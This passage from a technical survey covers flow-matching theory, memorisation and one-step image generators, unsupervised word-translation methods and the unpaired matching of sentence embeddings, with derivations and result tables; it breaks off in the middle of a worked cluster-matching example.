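$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,x_1,t}\,\big\|u_\theta(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2.$$

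To generate an image, a program starts from fresh noise at $t=0$ and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction until $t=1$. Diffusion models solve a similar regression problem, usually by predicting the noise in a noisy image. Given $x_t$ and $t$, the predicted noise also determines the predicted clean image and direction.

The target $x_1-x_0$ depends only on the data and a random-number generator, so no second network can change it. Training minimises a single loss, so the rotation seen in GAN training can't arise.

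The best prediction is a conditional mean. Fix a point $x$ and a time $t$, write $Y=x_1-x_0$, and let $m$ be the average of $Y$ over all pairs that produce $x_t=x$. For any prediction $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|u-Y\|^2\,\big|\,x_t=x\big]=\|u-m\|^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\|m-Y\|^2\,\big|\,x_t=x\big].$$

The cross term vanishes because $Y-m$ averages to zero. The last term doesn't depend on $u$, so the minimum is at $u=m$. Since $x_1-x_0=(x_1-x_t)/(1-t)$, the minimiser is

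$$u^*(x,t)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_1\,|\,x_t=x]-x}{1-t}.$$

Here the average only sets the direction of the next small step, so it need not cause the blur that averaging usually does. Exactly following these directions turns the noise distribution into the data distribution.

### The exact solution copies the training set

With $n$ training images $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$, the conditional mean has a closed form, which Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, use to study what networks learn. If the image in the mixture was $x^{(i)}$, then $x_t$ is Gaussian with mean $t\,x^{(i)}$ and standard deviation $1-t$. Bayes' rule gives

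$$\hat u^*(x,t)=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,\frac{x^{(i)}-x}{1-t},\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{e^{-\|x-t x^{(i)}\|^2/2(1-t)^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x-t x^{(j)}\|^2/2(1-t)^2}}.$$

The weighted average $\sum_i\lambda_i x^{(i)}$ is the exact denoiser: the best guess, in squared error, at the clean image behind $x$.

For a data set with two points, $-1$ and $1$, the denoiser is $\tanh\!\big(xt/(1-t)^2\big)$. At $x=0.3$ and $t=0.5$ it returns 0.54, because the point 1 is more likely but $-1$ is still possible. With $x$ unchanged and $t=0.8$, it returns 1.00 to two decimal places. As $t$ approaches 1, the nearest training point takes all the weight, so every path ends on a training point.

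With photographs too, a network that minimised the loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so a network can generate new images only if it departs from the exact solution.

### Where new images come from

One explanation was that the target is random. The network receives many different directions for nearly the same mixture, so it might never learn their exact average. Bertrand and colleagues found that this hardly applies to images. On CIFAR-10, the exact solution starts pointing almost straight at a single training image before $t=0.2$, so the target is barely random for most of the path. They also trained networks on less random targets, which averaged the directions to as many as 1,000 training images. Test scores did not get worse and usually improved slightly.

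In other experiments, they traced the new images to approximation error. They trained a network with 34 million parameters on between 10 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 10 images, the network matched the exact solution closely and did not generalise. With about 3,000 or more, it matched the solution less closely, and its output was further from the nearest training images.

To find out when the network's errors matter, one experiment followed the exact solution up to some time and the trained network after that. Switching at $t=0.2$ gave images as novel as those from the network alone, while switching at $t=0.4$ nearly reproduced the training image that the exact solution would have reached. To produce new images, the network therefore has to depart from the exact solution early, before the path is fixed on one training image.

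A large network may be able to represent the exact solution, but Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that training usually stops before reaching it. They trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale faces. A network with 4 million parameters produced good images after about 100,000 steps, however many faces there were, and began copying only after about 300 steps per training face. With 1,000 faces, it therefore produced good images without copying between roughly 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 32,768 faces, that range extended to almost 10 million steps.

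Copying still began later with more faces when every update used the whole data set, so fewer repetitions of each face can't explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the exact solution being very irregular when little noise remains. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first and need far longer to fit the irregular part.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out what a convolutional network learns instead. Such a network computes each part of its output from nearby pixels and applies the same rule at every location. The best denoiser under these two restrictions compares patches instead of whole images, so different parts of a picture can move towards different training images and form a new mosaic of training patches. After they calibrated one time-dependent setting, their formula predicted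 the outputs of trained networks with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96 on four data sets. These networks were purely convolutional, whereas many current generators are transformers. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a similar patch-matching rule for diffusion on discrete tokens.

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) consider it largely settled that large models don't copy their training images because training ends long before copying would begin. They see what a network learns before that point as the main open question. They also found that FID can't detect when a model starts copying. As their CIFAR-10 models went from generating new images to copying, the FID to the training images stayed almost equal to the FID to unseen test images. The regression loss isn't a good guide to picture quality either,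 so flow matching doesn't fully solve the monitoring problem that GANs have.

### A GAN, a flow and a diffusion model on one task

Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Difference Flows*, compared several types of generator on the same task, which was to predict the future states of simulated bodies, such as a walking robot, over an average horizon of 100 steps. The GAN followed the R3GAN recipe. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between generated and true states (lower is better), averaged over three seeds, with the spread in brackets.

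| Domain | GAN | Variational autoencoder | Diffusion | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.203 (0.037) | 0.410 (0.036) | 0.149 (0.001) | 0.062 (0.003) |
| Walker | 24.51 (0.89) | 111.73 (2.53) | 20.58 (0.24) | 13.53 (0.11) |
| Cheetah | 23.97 (0.46) | 83.77 (0.41) | 20.22 (0.26) | 12.26 (0.02) |
| Quadruped | 36,772 (13,898) | 60.27 (0.28) | 28.33 (0.33) | 15.73 (0.06) |

The flow and diffusion columns show the basic versions, without the paper's proposed improvements. Flow matching performed best in every domain and varied much less between seeds than the GAN. On the quadruped, some GAN runs evidently failed outright.

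The loss may not account for the whole gap. Farebrother and colleagues matched the networks in size, but the flow and diffusion models used a U-Net style while the GAN and the autoencoder used simpler fully connected networks. Each model in this task also trains partly on its own earlier predictions, so errors can compound in a way they don't when the data are photographs.

### The cost of many steps

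Flow matching is easier to train than a GAN but slower at generating images. A GAN runs its generator once per image, whereas a flow model must recompute the sample's direction at each step. SiT, a flow-matching transformer from 2024, takes 250 steps for its best results. These results also use guidance, which runs the network twice per step, with and without the class label, and exaggerates the difference so that the image fits the label better. The total is therefore 500 network evaluations per image.

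The two-point data set shows why the steps can't simply be longer. Start from the noise value 0.6 and follow the exact solution in equal steps:

| Steps | End point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1.00 |

At $t=0$ the noise contains no information about the image, so the best direction points at the average of all the data. A single step lands exactly on that average, which for photographs would be a grey blur.

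MeanFlow, from 2025, trains a network to predict the whole jump. Instead of the direction at one moment, it learns the average direction between times $s$ and $t$ along a path:

$$\bar u(x_s,s,t)=\frac{1}{t-s}\int_s^t u^*(x_\tau,\tau)\,d\tau.$$

For the path from 0.6 to 1, the average over the full interval is 0.4, and one step of that size reaches the data. Computing the integral for every training example would be too slow. Differentiating the definition with respect to $s$ gives a condition that can serve as a regression target instead:

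$$\bar u=u^*(x_s,s)+(t-s)\,\frac{d\bar u}{ds}.$$

In practice, $x_1-x_0$ replaces $u^*$, and the derivative comes from the network itself. The target therefore changes during training, even though there is no adversary.

Inductive moment matching, also from 2025, trains jumps from different noise levels to produce matching distributions, as measured by the MMD. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, it reached an FID of 7.77 in one step and 3.99 in two, while the largest MeanFlow model reached 3.43 in one step.

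### Why adversaries came back

In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that methods of this kind waste capacity because a network that only needs to make one jump must also learn all the intermediate ones, and errors pass from one to the next. On large text-to-image and video tasks, these methods still tend to produce slightly blurry results. A discriminator scores only the finished picture and penalises blur, so many leading few-step generators use adversarial training for final refinement.

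In adversarial post-training, a generator first learns by diffusion or flow matching and is then trained further against a discriminator. This avoids the hardest part of GAN training, because the generated images already resemble real ones when adversarial training starts. The local convergence theorems for GANs might then apply, but nobody has shown that a pretrained generator is close enough to the solution.

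*Continuous Adversarial MeanFlow for Few-Step Generative Adaptation from Any Parameterization* (2026) gives some evidence that the order matters. It adapts an ImageNet generator to five other image collections with three adversarial methods. These methods gave average FIDs of 15.97 to 20.88 on their own and 8.50 to 10.83 after a MeanFlow stage. The MeanFlow stage alone gave 11.34. The scores show that the two kinds of training complement each other, but they don't measure one-step quality, because each image took 250 evaluations.

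Lin and colleagues instead train from scratch, with an extra term that tells the generator which noise should become which image. An ordinary GAN only has to match the overall distribution. For the two-point data set, it could send positive noise to 1 and negative noise to $-1$, or the reverse, or use countless other splits. They argue that the generator keeps drifting between such maps during training. Their remedy is to add

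$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\,\tfrac1d\|G(z)-z\|^2$$

to the generator's loss, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. The term favours the map that moves the noise least, which is unique when the noise is Gaussian. In the two-point example, keeping the signs costs 0.40 on average and reversing them costs 3.60.

They tested the term on a standard transformer, using the relativistic loss with R1 and R2. Without it, training diverged at all three penalty weights they tried, with FIDs above 170 after 20 passes through the data. With it, the best settings gave an FID of 53.90 at the same point. Results still depend on the weight $\lambda$. If it is too large, the generator returns its input unchanged, and one setting gave scores that varied by 62 either side of the average of two runs. Keeping $\lambda$ constant also limits the generator. After 100 passes, FID was 29.4 with a constant weight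 and 8.51 with one that shrank during training.

The finished model reached an FID of 2.38 in one step with guidance and 3.98 without it. SiT, with the same architecture and the same compressed images, scored 8.30 without guidance in 250 steps. Lin and colleagues suggest that squared error treats all differences between pixels alike, whereas a discriminator can learn which ones matter. With guidance, SiT scores 2.06, so the adversarial model loses its advantage. Its training also took 1.88 times as much computation as that of a comparable non-adversarial one-step model.

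### One step without an adversary

Newer methods also judge finished images but compute the generator's targets directly. In drifting, each generated sample $x$ gets a displacement

$$V(x)=m_p(x)-m_q(x),$$

where $m_p$ is a weighted average of real samples and $m_q$ of generated ones, with more weight on those near $x$. The program adds $V(x)$ to the sample, freezes the result as a target, and trains the generator towards it by squared error. It then computes new targets. If the real and generated distributions are equal, the two averages cancel and the samples stop moving. The converse does not hold for every displacement rule of this kind, so samples could in principle stop before the distributions match.

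W-Flow, from *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), takes its displacements from a smoothed optimal transport distance. All samples share the generator's weights, so moving one may disturb another. TDAC, from *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (Liang, Huang and Ling, 2026), therefore looks for displacements that the generator can fit with small weight changes, while keeping a set fraction of the expected progress. For a linear approximation of the generator, the size of the weight change needed for a displacement has a closed form.

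The table shows how scores on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels have changed. Liang and colleagues collected the figures from the original papers, whose settings differ.

| Model | Year | Adversary | Evaluations per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 2022 | yes | 1 | 2.30 |
| SiT | 2024 | no | 500 | 2.06 |
| MeanFlow | 2025 | no | 1 | 3.43 |
| Adversarial flow | November 2025 | yes | 1 | 2.38 |
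| Improved MeanFlow | 2026 | no | 1 | 1.72 |
| Drifting | February 2026 | no | 1 | 1.54 |
| W-Flow | May 2026 | no | 1 | 1.29 |
| TDAC | October 2026 | no | 1 | 1.05 |

By this measure, one-step generators trained without an adversary have overtaken both the adversarial ones and many slower diffusion models. Their training results also seem predictable. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) reports an FID of 1.53 for its own close equivalent of the smallest W-Flow model, compared with 1.52 for the released version. Two runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but GAN runs rarely match that closely.

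The ranking at the bottom of the table is less certain than its decimal places make it look, because an FID below 1.68, the score for real photographs, does not necessarily mean better pictures. The retrained W-Flow equivalent had an FID of 1.53 but scored 11.64 on an average of normalised Fréchet distances over six encoders. A larger one-step generator in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) scored 1.45 on that average, although three of the six encoders had been used in its training.

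Drifting, W-Flow and TDAC also depend on a pretrained encoder to measure which images are similar. *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026) removed the encoder and trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Standard drifting then had an FID of 124.94, far worse than the 28.59 of SNGAN, a 2018 GAN with spectral normalisation. Learning a suitable representation alongside the generator lowered the FID to 12.81.

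## Can word translations be found without a dictionary or an adversary?

Flow matching can pair noise with photographs at random because any noise sample may become any photograph. Word translation needs specific pairs, since each word has only a few correct translations. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers nevertheless learned to find these pairs from separate texts in two languages, first with a GAN and soon without one.

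Methods for finding word translations without a dictionary start from word embeddings. A program reads a large body of text in one language and gives each word a vector, typically of 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) points out that the training loss usually depends only on distances or dot products, so rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged. English and German embeddings therefore end up with unrelated orientations. But "two" should be about as close to "three" as *zwei* is to *drei*. If the two sets of vectors have nearly the same shape, a single rotation or reflection lines them up, and an English word's translation is the German word with the nearest vector.

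### The solution when pairs are known

Suppose a dictionary is available. Put the English vectors in the columns of a matrix $X$ and their translations, in the same order, in the columns of $Y$. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection $W$ that minimises $\|WX-Y\|^2$. Because $W$ preserves lengths,

$$\|WX-Y\|^2=\|X\|^2+\|Y\|^2-2\,\mathrm{Tr}(WXY^\top),$$

and only the last term depends on $W$. Take the singular value decomposition $YX^\top=U\Sigma V^\top$, with singular values $\sigma_i$. Then

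$$\mathrm{Tr}(WXY^\top)=\mathrm{Tr}(U^\top WV\,\Sigma)=\sum_i\sigma_i Z_{ii},\qquad Z=U^\top WV.$$

$Z$ is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when $Z$ is the identity, which gives

$$W=UV^\top.$$

For a two-dimensional example, let the English vectors be $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and their translations $(0,2)$ and $(-1,0)$. Then

$$YX^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=UV^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

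The singular values, 4 and 1, reflect only the lengths of the vectors. Dropping them leaves a quarter turn, which maps both words exactly. If the second translation is $(-1,1)$ instead, the first pair still requires a turn of 90 degrees, but the second requires 45. The formula returns 79 degrees, which is closer to 90 because the first pair's vectors are longer.

Maystre and colleagues proved that if corresponding dot products in the two clouds differ by $\delta$ (root mean square), the average squared distance between matching points after alignment is at most $\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$ in $D$ dimensions. With $D=300$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 0.24, compared with about 2 for unrelated vectors of length 1. They use the alignment formula to make successive versions of a film recommender's embeddings interchangeable, with each film supplying a known pair.

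### An adversary finds the first rotation

Without a dictionary, nobody knows which column of $Y$ corresponds to which column of $X$. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) uses a GAN to find an initial mapping. The generator is only the matrix $W$. The discriminator, a network with two hidden layers, is trained to distinguish rotated English vectors from real vectors in the other language. After each update, a correction moves $W$ closer to an orthogonal matrix.

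The resulting rotation is rough, so a refinement stage follows. It pairs frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours, treats the pairs as a dictionary, and applies the Procrustes formula to get a better rotation. That rotation gives a better dictionary, and the two steps can be repeated.

Looking up the nearest neighbour has a flaw of its own. In high dimensions, some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of many others. Conneau and colleagues therefore score a pair by

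$$2\cos(Wx,y)-r(Wx)-r(y),$$

where $r$ is a vector's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. This penalises hubs. With a known dictionary of 5,000 words, it raised accuracy from English to French from 74.9 to 81.1 per cent. Accuracy here is the share of 1,500 test words for which the top-scoring candidate, out of 200,000, is a correct translation.

From English to Spanish, the adversarial rotation scored 75.7 per cent. Refinement raised this to 81.7 per cent, slightly above the 81.4 per cent that Procrustes scored with the 5,000-word dictionary. From English to Russian, the refined rotation scored 44.0 per cent, while Procrustes with the dictionary scored 51.7 per cent.

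### Where it fails

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the same method on more languages. From English to Estonian, Finnish and Greek, accuracy was below 0.1 per cent, though about one random seed in ten did work, reaching roughly 33 per cent, the same level as Turkish. A much larger Finnish corpus, of 1.7 billion words, didn't help. Even English to Spanish accuracy fell to about zero when the two sets of text came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medicine, or when the two sets of embeddings came from different algorithms.

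Adversarial training fails partly because the clouds have different shapes. Søgaard and colleagues drew ten random samples of frequent English nouns and linked each noun to its nearest neighbour. The Spanish translations formed the same network of links in only one sample. But shape can't be the whole explanation, because usable rotations existed that adversarial training usually failed to find. On the same data, treating identically spelled words as translations and applying Procrustes gave 31 per cent for Estonian, 28 for Finnish and 43 for Greek.

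### Principal components and many restarts

A natural alternative to the discriminator is to match the means and covariances of the two sets of word vectors, which can be computed with formulas. Conneau and colleagues tried this without success. Matching covariances aligns the principal axes of the two sets but doesn't determine the direction along each axis, so 50 axes still allow $2^{50}$ combinations of signs.

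Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, used principal components only as a starting point:

1. Take the 5,000 most frequent words in each language and reduce their vectors to 50 principal components.
2. Match every word to its nearest neighbour in the other language.
3. Fit linear maps in both directions to these matches, with a penalty if a word does not return to its starting point after a round trip.
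4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a hundred times, then continue with the full 300-dimensional vectors.

Most runs fail to converge. The success rate was 16.8 per cent from English to Spanish and 1.2 per cent from English to Arabic. The method therefore uses 500 runs with randomised principal components and keeps the one whose matched words lie closest together. Successful runs stand out clearly on this measure, so choosing one needs no dictionary. Each run takes 47 seconds on an ordinary processor. All 500 would take about six and a half hours in sequence, but they can run in parallel.

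This method worked on Farsi, Hindi and Bengali, where the GAN failed, but it failed on Chinese, where the GAN worked. Neither worked on Vietnamese.

### Matching similarity profiles

In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) avoided the unknown rotation by comparing word similarities within each language, which rotation does not affect. For example, if "two" has similarity 1 to itself, 0.8 to "three" and 0.1 to "cat", the German list for *zwei* should contain the same numbers in an unknown order. Sorting both lists removes the difference in order, and pairing words with similar sorted lists produces the first dictionary.

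That dictionary was right for only 0.52 per cent of words from English to Italian, but it still contains some information. The rotation fitted to it gives true translation pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.112, compared with 0.009 for a random rotation and 0.582 for the best supervised one.

Refinement then alternates between Procrustes and building a new dictionary. Like k-means, which alternates between centres and clusters, it can stop at a bad local optimum. To escape, Artetxe and colleagues at first ignore a random 90 per cent of the similarities when building each dictionary, and ignore fewer whenever progress stalls. They also build the dictionary in both directions and correct for hubs. When they started from a random dictionary instead of one built from the profiles, all 40 runs on four language pairs failed.

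### Solving for the rotation and the matching together

Another approach states the whole problem as one minimisation. Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, look for a rotation $W$ and a one-to-one matching $P$, a matrix that reorders the columns of $Y$:

$$\min_{W,\,P}\;\|WX-YP\|^2.$$

Procrustes gives the mapping $W$ if the matching $P$ is known, and finding $P$ for a known $W$ is a linear assignment problem. Both problems can be solved exactly, but simply alternating between them soon gets stuck, and exact assignment is too slow for large vocabularies. The algorithm therefore draws a batch of words from each language, finds an approximate matching, moves $W$ a small step towards the Procrustes solution for that matching, and repeats with a new batch.

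The starting point comes from the similarity matrices $K_X=X^\top X$ and $K_Y=Y^\top Y$. A perfect matching $P$ would satisfy $K_YP=PK_X$, whatever the rotation. Finding the closest matching is a quadratic assignment problem, which is hard in general. It becomes convex if each word can be split among several partners, with the shares in every row and column of $P$ adding up to 1. Grave and colleagues solve this convex version for 2,500 frequent words and fit the first rotation to the result.

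The convex initialisation was tested on pairs of English embeddings, where the correct matches are known. The two embeddings in each pair differed in random seed, training text, context window or algorithm. Random initialisation gave accuracies between 39 and 70 per cent, while the convex initialisation gave at least 98 per cent every time.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, left the rotation out altogether. If $C$ and $C'$ contain the similarities within each language, they minimise

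$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(C_{ik}-C'_{jl})^2\,\Gamma_{ij}\Gamma_{kl},$$

where $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the share of word $i$ matched to word $j$. Three words are enough to show the idea, using distances instead of similarities. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 apart, $b$ and $c$ 2 apart, and $a$ and $c$ 3 apart. In the other language, let $x$ and $y$ be 2 apart, $y$ and $z$ 1 apart, and $x$ and $z$ 3 apart. Only the matching of $a$ to $z$, $b$ to $y$ and $c$ to $x$ preserves all three distances.

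The objective is not convex, but each step only requires solving an ordinary optimal transport problem. The method can match about 20,000 words on a personal computer, and Procrustes alignment then extends the matching to the rest. Unlike a discriminator's loss, the objective fell at every step and correlated closely with translation accuracy.

### How the methods compare

The table gives the final accuracy from English that each paper reported on the test set of Conneau and colleagues, in per cent.

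| Method | Spanish | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes with 5,000-word dictionary | 81.4 | 73.5 | 51.7 |
| Adversary, then refinement | 81.7 | 74.0 | 44.0 |
| Principal components with 500 starts | 82.1 | 74.7 | 47.5 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | 82.8 | 75.4 | 43.7 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | 81.7 | 71.9 | 45.1 |

The differences for Spanish mean little, because with 1,500 test words a score of 82 per cent has a standard error of about one point. The test dictionaries also contain wrong translations because a program compiled them, a criticism that *A survey of neural-network-based methods utilising comparable data for finding translation equivalents* (2024) reports. For Russian, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list a score of 52.4 for the adversarial method, but the original paper reports 44.0.

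These embeddings came from Wikipedia, whose language editions cover similar subjects. Artetxe and colleagues used less closely related texts and ran each method ten times. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 5 per cent. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the same data.

| From English to | Adversary: successes, best accuracy | Profiles: successes, best accuracy | Gromov-Wasserstein: accuracy |
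|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 3 of 10, 45.4 | 10 of 10, 48.5 | 49.2 |
| German | 9 of 10, 47.3 | 10 of 10, 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Spanish | 6 of 10, 36.2 | 10 of 10, 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Finnish | 0 of 10, 1.6 | 10 of 10, 33.5 | 18.3 |

This evidence suggests that the adversary is the weakest part of the original method. Its best runs were nearly as accurate as the others on three of the four pairs, but training did not reliably produce such runs.

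### The first step on its own

Each of the newer methods changed the refinement as well as the first step, so these comparisons don't show which change helped. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2019) separated the two in *Comparing Unsupervised Word Translation Methods Step by Step*. They ran each method ten times, translating into English from six languages chosen because GANs had been unstable on them. Without refinement, the best GAN runs averaged 17.7 per cent, while the starting steps of Hoshen and Wolf, Artetxe and colleagues, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola never exceeded 0.1 per cent.

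They then refined the results of the GAN and the profile method in the same way, first with plain Procrustes and then with the version that randomly ignores some similarities. For the GAN, the table shows the best of ten runs. In the second case, they chose that run without a dictionary, using the average similarity of the supposed translations.

| Into English from | GAN runs that failed | GAN, plain | Profiles, plain | GAN, randomised | Profiles, randomised |
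|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 9 of 10 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Farsi | 3 of 10 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 41.5 | 40.2 |
| Finnish | 1 of 10 | 58.9 | 60.5 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| Latvian | 9 of 10 | 33.2 | 0.1 | 44.1 | 41.6 |
| Turkish | 2 of 10 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 62.8 | 60.6 |
| Vietnamese | 9 of 10 | 51.3 | 0.3 | 54.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 5.5 of 10 | 45.4 | 27.0 | 52.1 | 42.3 |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that GANs are the better starting point and that the reported improvements came from refinement. The second conclusion is well supported. For Estonian and Latvian, changing only the refinement raised the profile method's score from about 1 per cent or less to over 40 per cent.

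The first half is weaker than it sounds. They describe every other method as less stable than the GAN, but with plain Procrustes the profile method failed in 30 of 60 runs and the GAN in 33. (These counts come from their table, which disagrees with the failure counts in their text.) Almost all of the GAN's lead in the last two columns comes from Vietnamese. Without Vietnamese, the averages are 51.7 and 50.7.

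Accuracy before refinement is also a poor measure of a starting point. The Finnish profiles scored 0.1 per cent before refinement, which counts as a failure, yet plain Procrustes refinement raised that to 60.5 per cent. And the test removed the 500 restarts that Hoshen and Wolf rely on. If 1.2 per cent of runs converge, as for Arabic, the chance that ten runs all fail is about 89 per cent.

The GAN's scores depend on luck, since those for Estonian, Latvian and Vietnamese each come from a single successful run. If the true success rate is one in ten, another ten runs for each language would have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one success, and the chance of succeeding on all three languages would be about 28 per cent.

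Still, the GAN finds something that the other first steps miss, and this may come from the length of the vectors. When Hartmann and colleagues rescaled all vectors to length 1, as the profile method does from the outset, 90 per cent of GAN runs failed. They also took the generators from failed runs and moved them in a straight line towards the supervised solution. Translation accuracy rose immediately, but the discriminator's loss stayed flat until the generator was very close, so the loss gave no signal to move in that direction.

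The case against adversarial training is therefore narrower than the 2018 papers suggested. A classical method can replace it on most of these languages with little loss of accuracy, but the classical methods' initial guesses are no better than those from a successful GAN run. Both approaches depend on refinement, which is also classical.

### A small dictionary beats both

Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, tested the profile method on 15 varied languages, in all 210 translation directions. In 87 of these, accuracy was close to zero in all five runs. They then replaced the profiles with a real dictionary of 500 or 1,000 word pairs and kept the same refinement. This version never failed, and it did better than the unsupervised method in all 210 directions.

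Even 25 word pairs can be enough. Artetxe and colleagues cite their own earlier result of 28.2 per cent from English to Finnish with that many pairs, on the data where the adversary failed in all ten runs.

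## Can sentence and image embeddings be matched without pairs or an adversary?

Methods for translating words depend on most words in one language having a counterpart in the other, but whole sentences rarely have one, and two collections of texts may have no sentences in common. A sentence-embedding model turns each text into a single vector. Suppose one model has embedded the first collection and a different model has embedded the second. The task is to find a map that takes the first model's vector for any text close to the second model's vector for the same text.

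A GAN first matched embeddings without paired data in May 2025. By October, a sequence of classical steps had reached the same accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute.

### vec2vec

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the GAN, called vec2vec. An input network $A_1$ converts the first model's vectors into a shared format, a common network $T$ processes them, and an output network $B_2$ converts the result into the second model's format. The full translation is $F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1$, and $F_2=B_1\circ T\circ A_2$ translates in the other direction. Four discriminators are trained against these networks. Two compare translated vectors with real ones, one in each model's space, and two compare vectors in the shared format.

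Fooling the discriminators is not enough, because a map could produce a realistic set of vectors and still send every text to the wrong place. Jha and colleagues therefore add three losses:

- Reconstruction: a vector converted into the shared format and back should return to where it started.
- Cycle consistency: a vector translated into the other space and back should do the same, which means a low value of $\mathbb{E}\|F_2(F_1(x))-x\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|F_1(F_2(y))-y\|^2$.
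- Vector space preservation: translation should leave the dot products between vectors roughly unchanged.

A rotation would meet all three conditions automatically, since it is exactly reversible and keeps every dot product.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million short passages for each model and tested 20 translations among five text encoders. For each test passage, the program had to pick the right vector out of 8,192 candidates. Accuracy ranged from 82 to 100 per cent.

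Six of the 20 translations, those between GTE, Stella and E5, needed no matching method. These three encoders were derived from the same pretrained network, BERT, and their vectors were already compatible. Leaving the vectors unchanged gave an accuracy of 99 to 100 per cent for these six translations and zero for the other 14.

Classical matching appeared to work very poorly on those 14. Jha and colleagues tested several optimal transport solvers on an easier version of the task, with the same texts on both sides. The solvers' average rank for the correct match ranged from 2,664th to 3,888th, compared with about 4,096th for random guessing.

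But vec2vec was slow to train and unpredictable. Training one model took between one and seven days on a GPU, depending on the hardware and the encoders. To test the effect of the random seed, Jha and colleagues trained 15 runs for a pair of related encoders and 15 for an unrelated pair, each for ten passes through the data. Accuracy reached 80 per cent in 14 of the related runs but in only 3 of the unrelated ones. The appendix lists the same pair, E5 to GTE, for both groups, so it is unclear which encoders made up the unrelated pair. If the related pair was E5 to GTE, its 14 successes mean little, because unchanged vectors already score 100 per cent on that pair.

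If three in 15 runs succeed, five runs would all fail about a third of the time. The published accuracies come from the best of several initialisations, and someone without pairs would have no obvious way to tell which run was best.

Jha and colleagues also tested translation from GTE to GTR, an encoder built on a different network, with parts of the method removed one or two at a time. Accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero when they removed vector space preservation, cycle consistency or the discriminators for the shared format. It also fell to zero when they did not tune the training settings. These results are hard to interpret unless each test was repeated with several seeds, because the complete method can also fail.

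### Matching clusters instead of sentences

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) dropped the networks and searched for a map close to a rotation. The two collections share topics, even though individual sentences may have no counterpart. If both contain questions about sport, medicine and history, each set of vectors should have clusters for those topics, and two clusters that are similar in one model should be similar in the other.

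The method has seven steps:

1. Subtract the mean from each set of vectors and rescale every vector to length 1.
2. Run k-means separately on the two sets, with 20 clusters in each.
3. Compute the similarities between cluster centres within each set, and find the matching of centres that makes the two tables of similarities agree best.
4. Describe each vector by its similarity to each of the 20 matched centres.
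5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thirty times and join the results, so that each vector has a list of 600 similarities.
6. For each vector in the first set, find the 50 vectors in the second set with the most similar lists, and average them. The vector and this average form a pseudo-pair.
7. Apply the Procrustes formula to all the pseudo-pairs to get a first rotation.

Step 3 is a quadratic assignment problem. If $S^A_{ij}$ and $S^B_{ij}$ are the similarities between centres $i$ and $j$ in the two sets, and $\pi(i)$ is the partner of centre $i$, the best matching maximises

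$$\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

With three clusters in each set, there are six possible matchings. In the first set, centres 1 and 2 have similarity 0.9, centres 1 and 3 have 0.2, and centres 2 and 3 have 0.5. In the second set, centres 1 and 2 have similarity 0.5, centres 1 and 3 have 0.9, and centres 2 and 3 have 0.2. The table counts each pair of centres once and leaves out each centre's similarity to itself, which is the same for every matching.

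| Partners of centres 1, 2, 3 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.9·0.5 + 0.2·0.9 + 0.5·0.2 | 0.73 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.9·0.9 + 0.2·0.5 + 0.5·0.2 | 1.01 |
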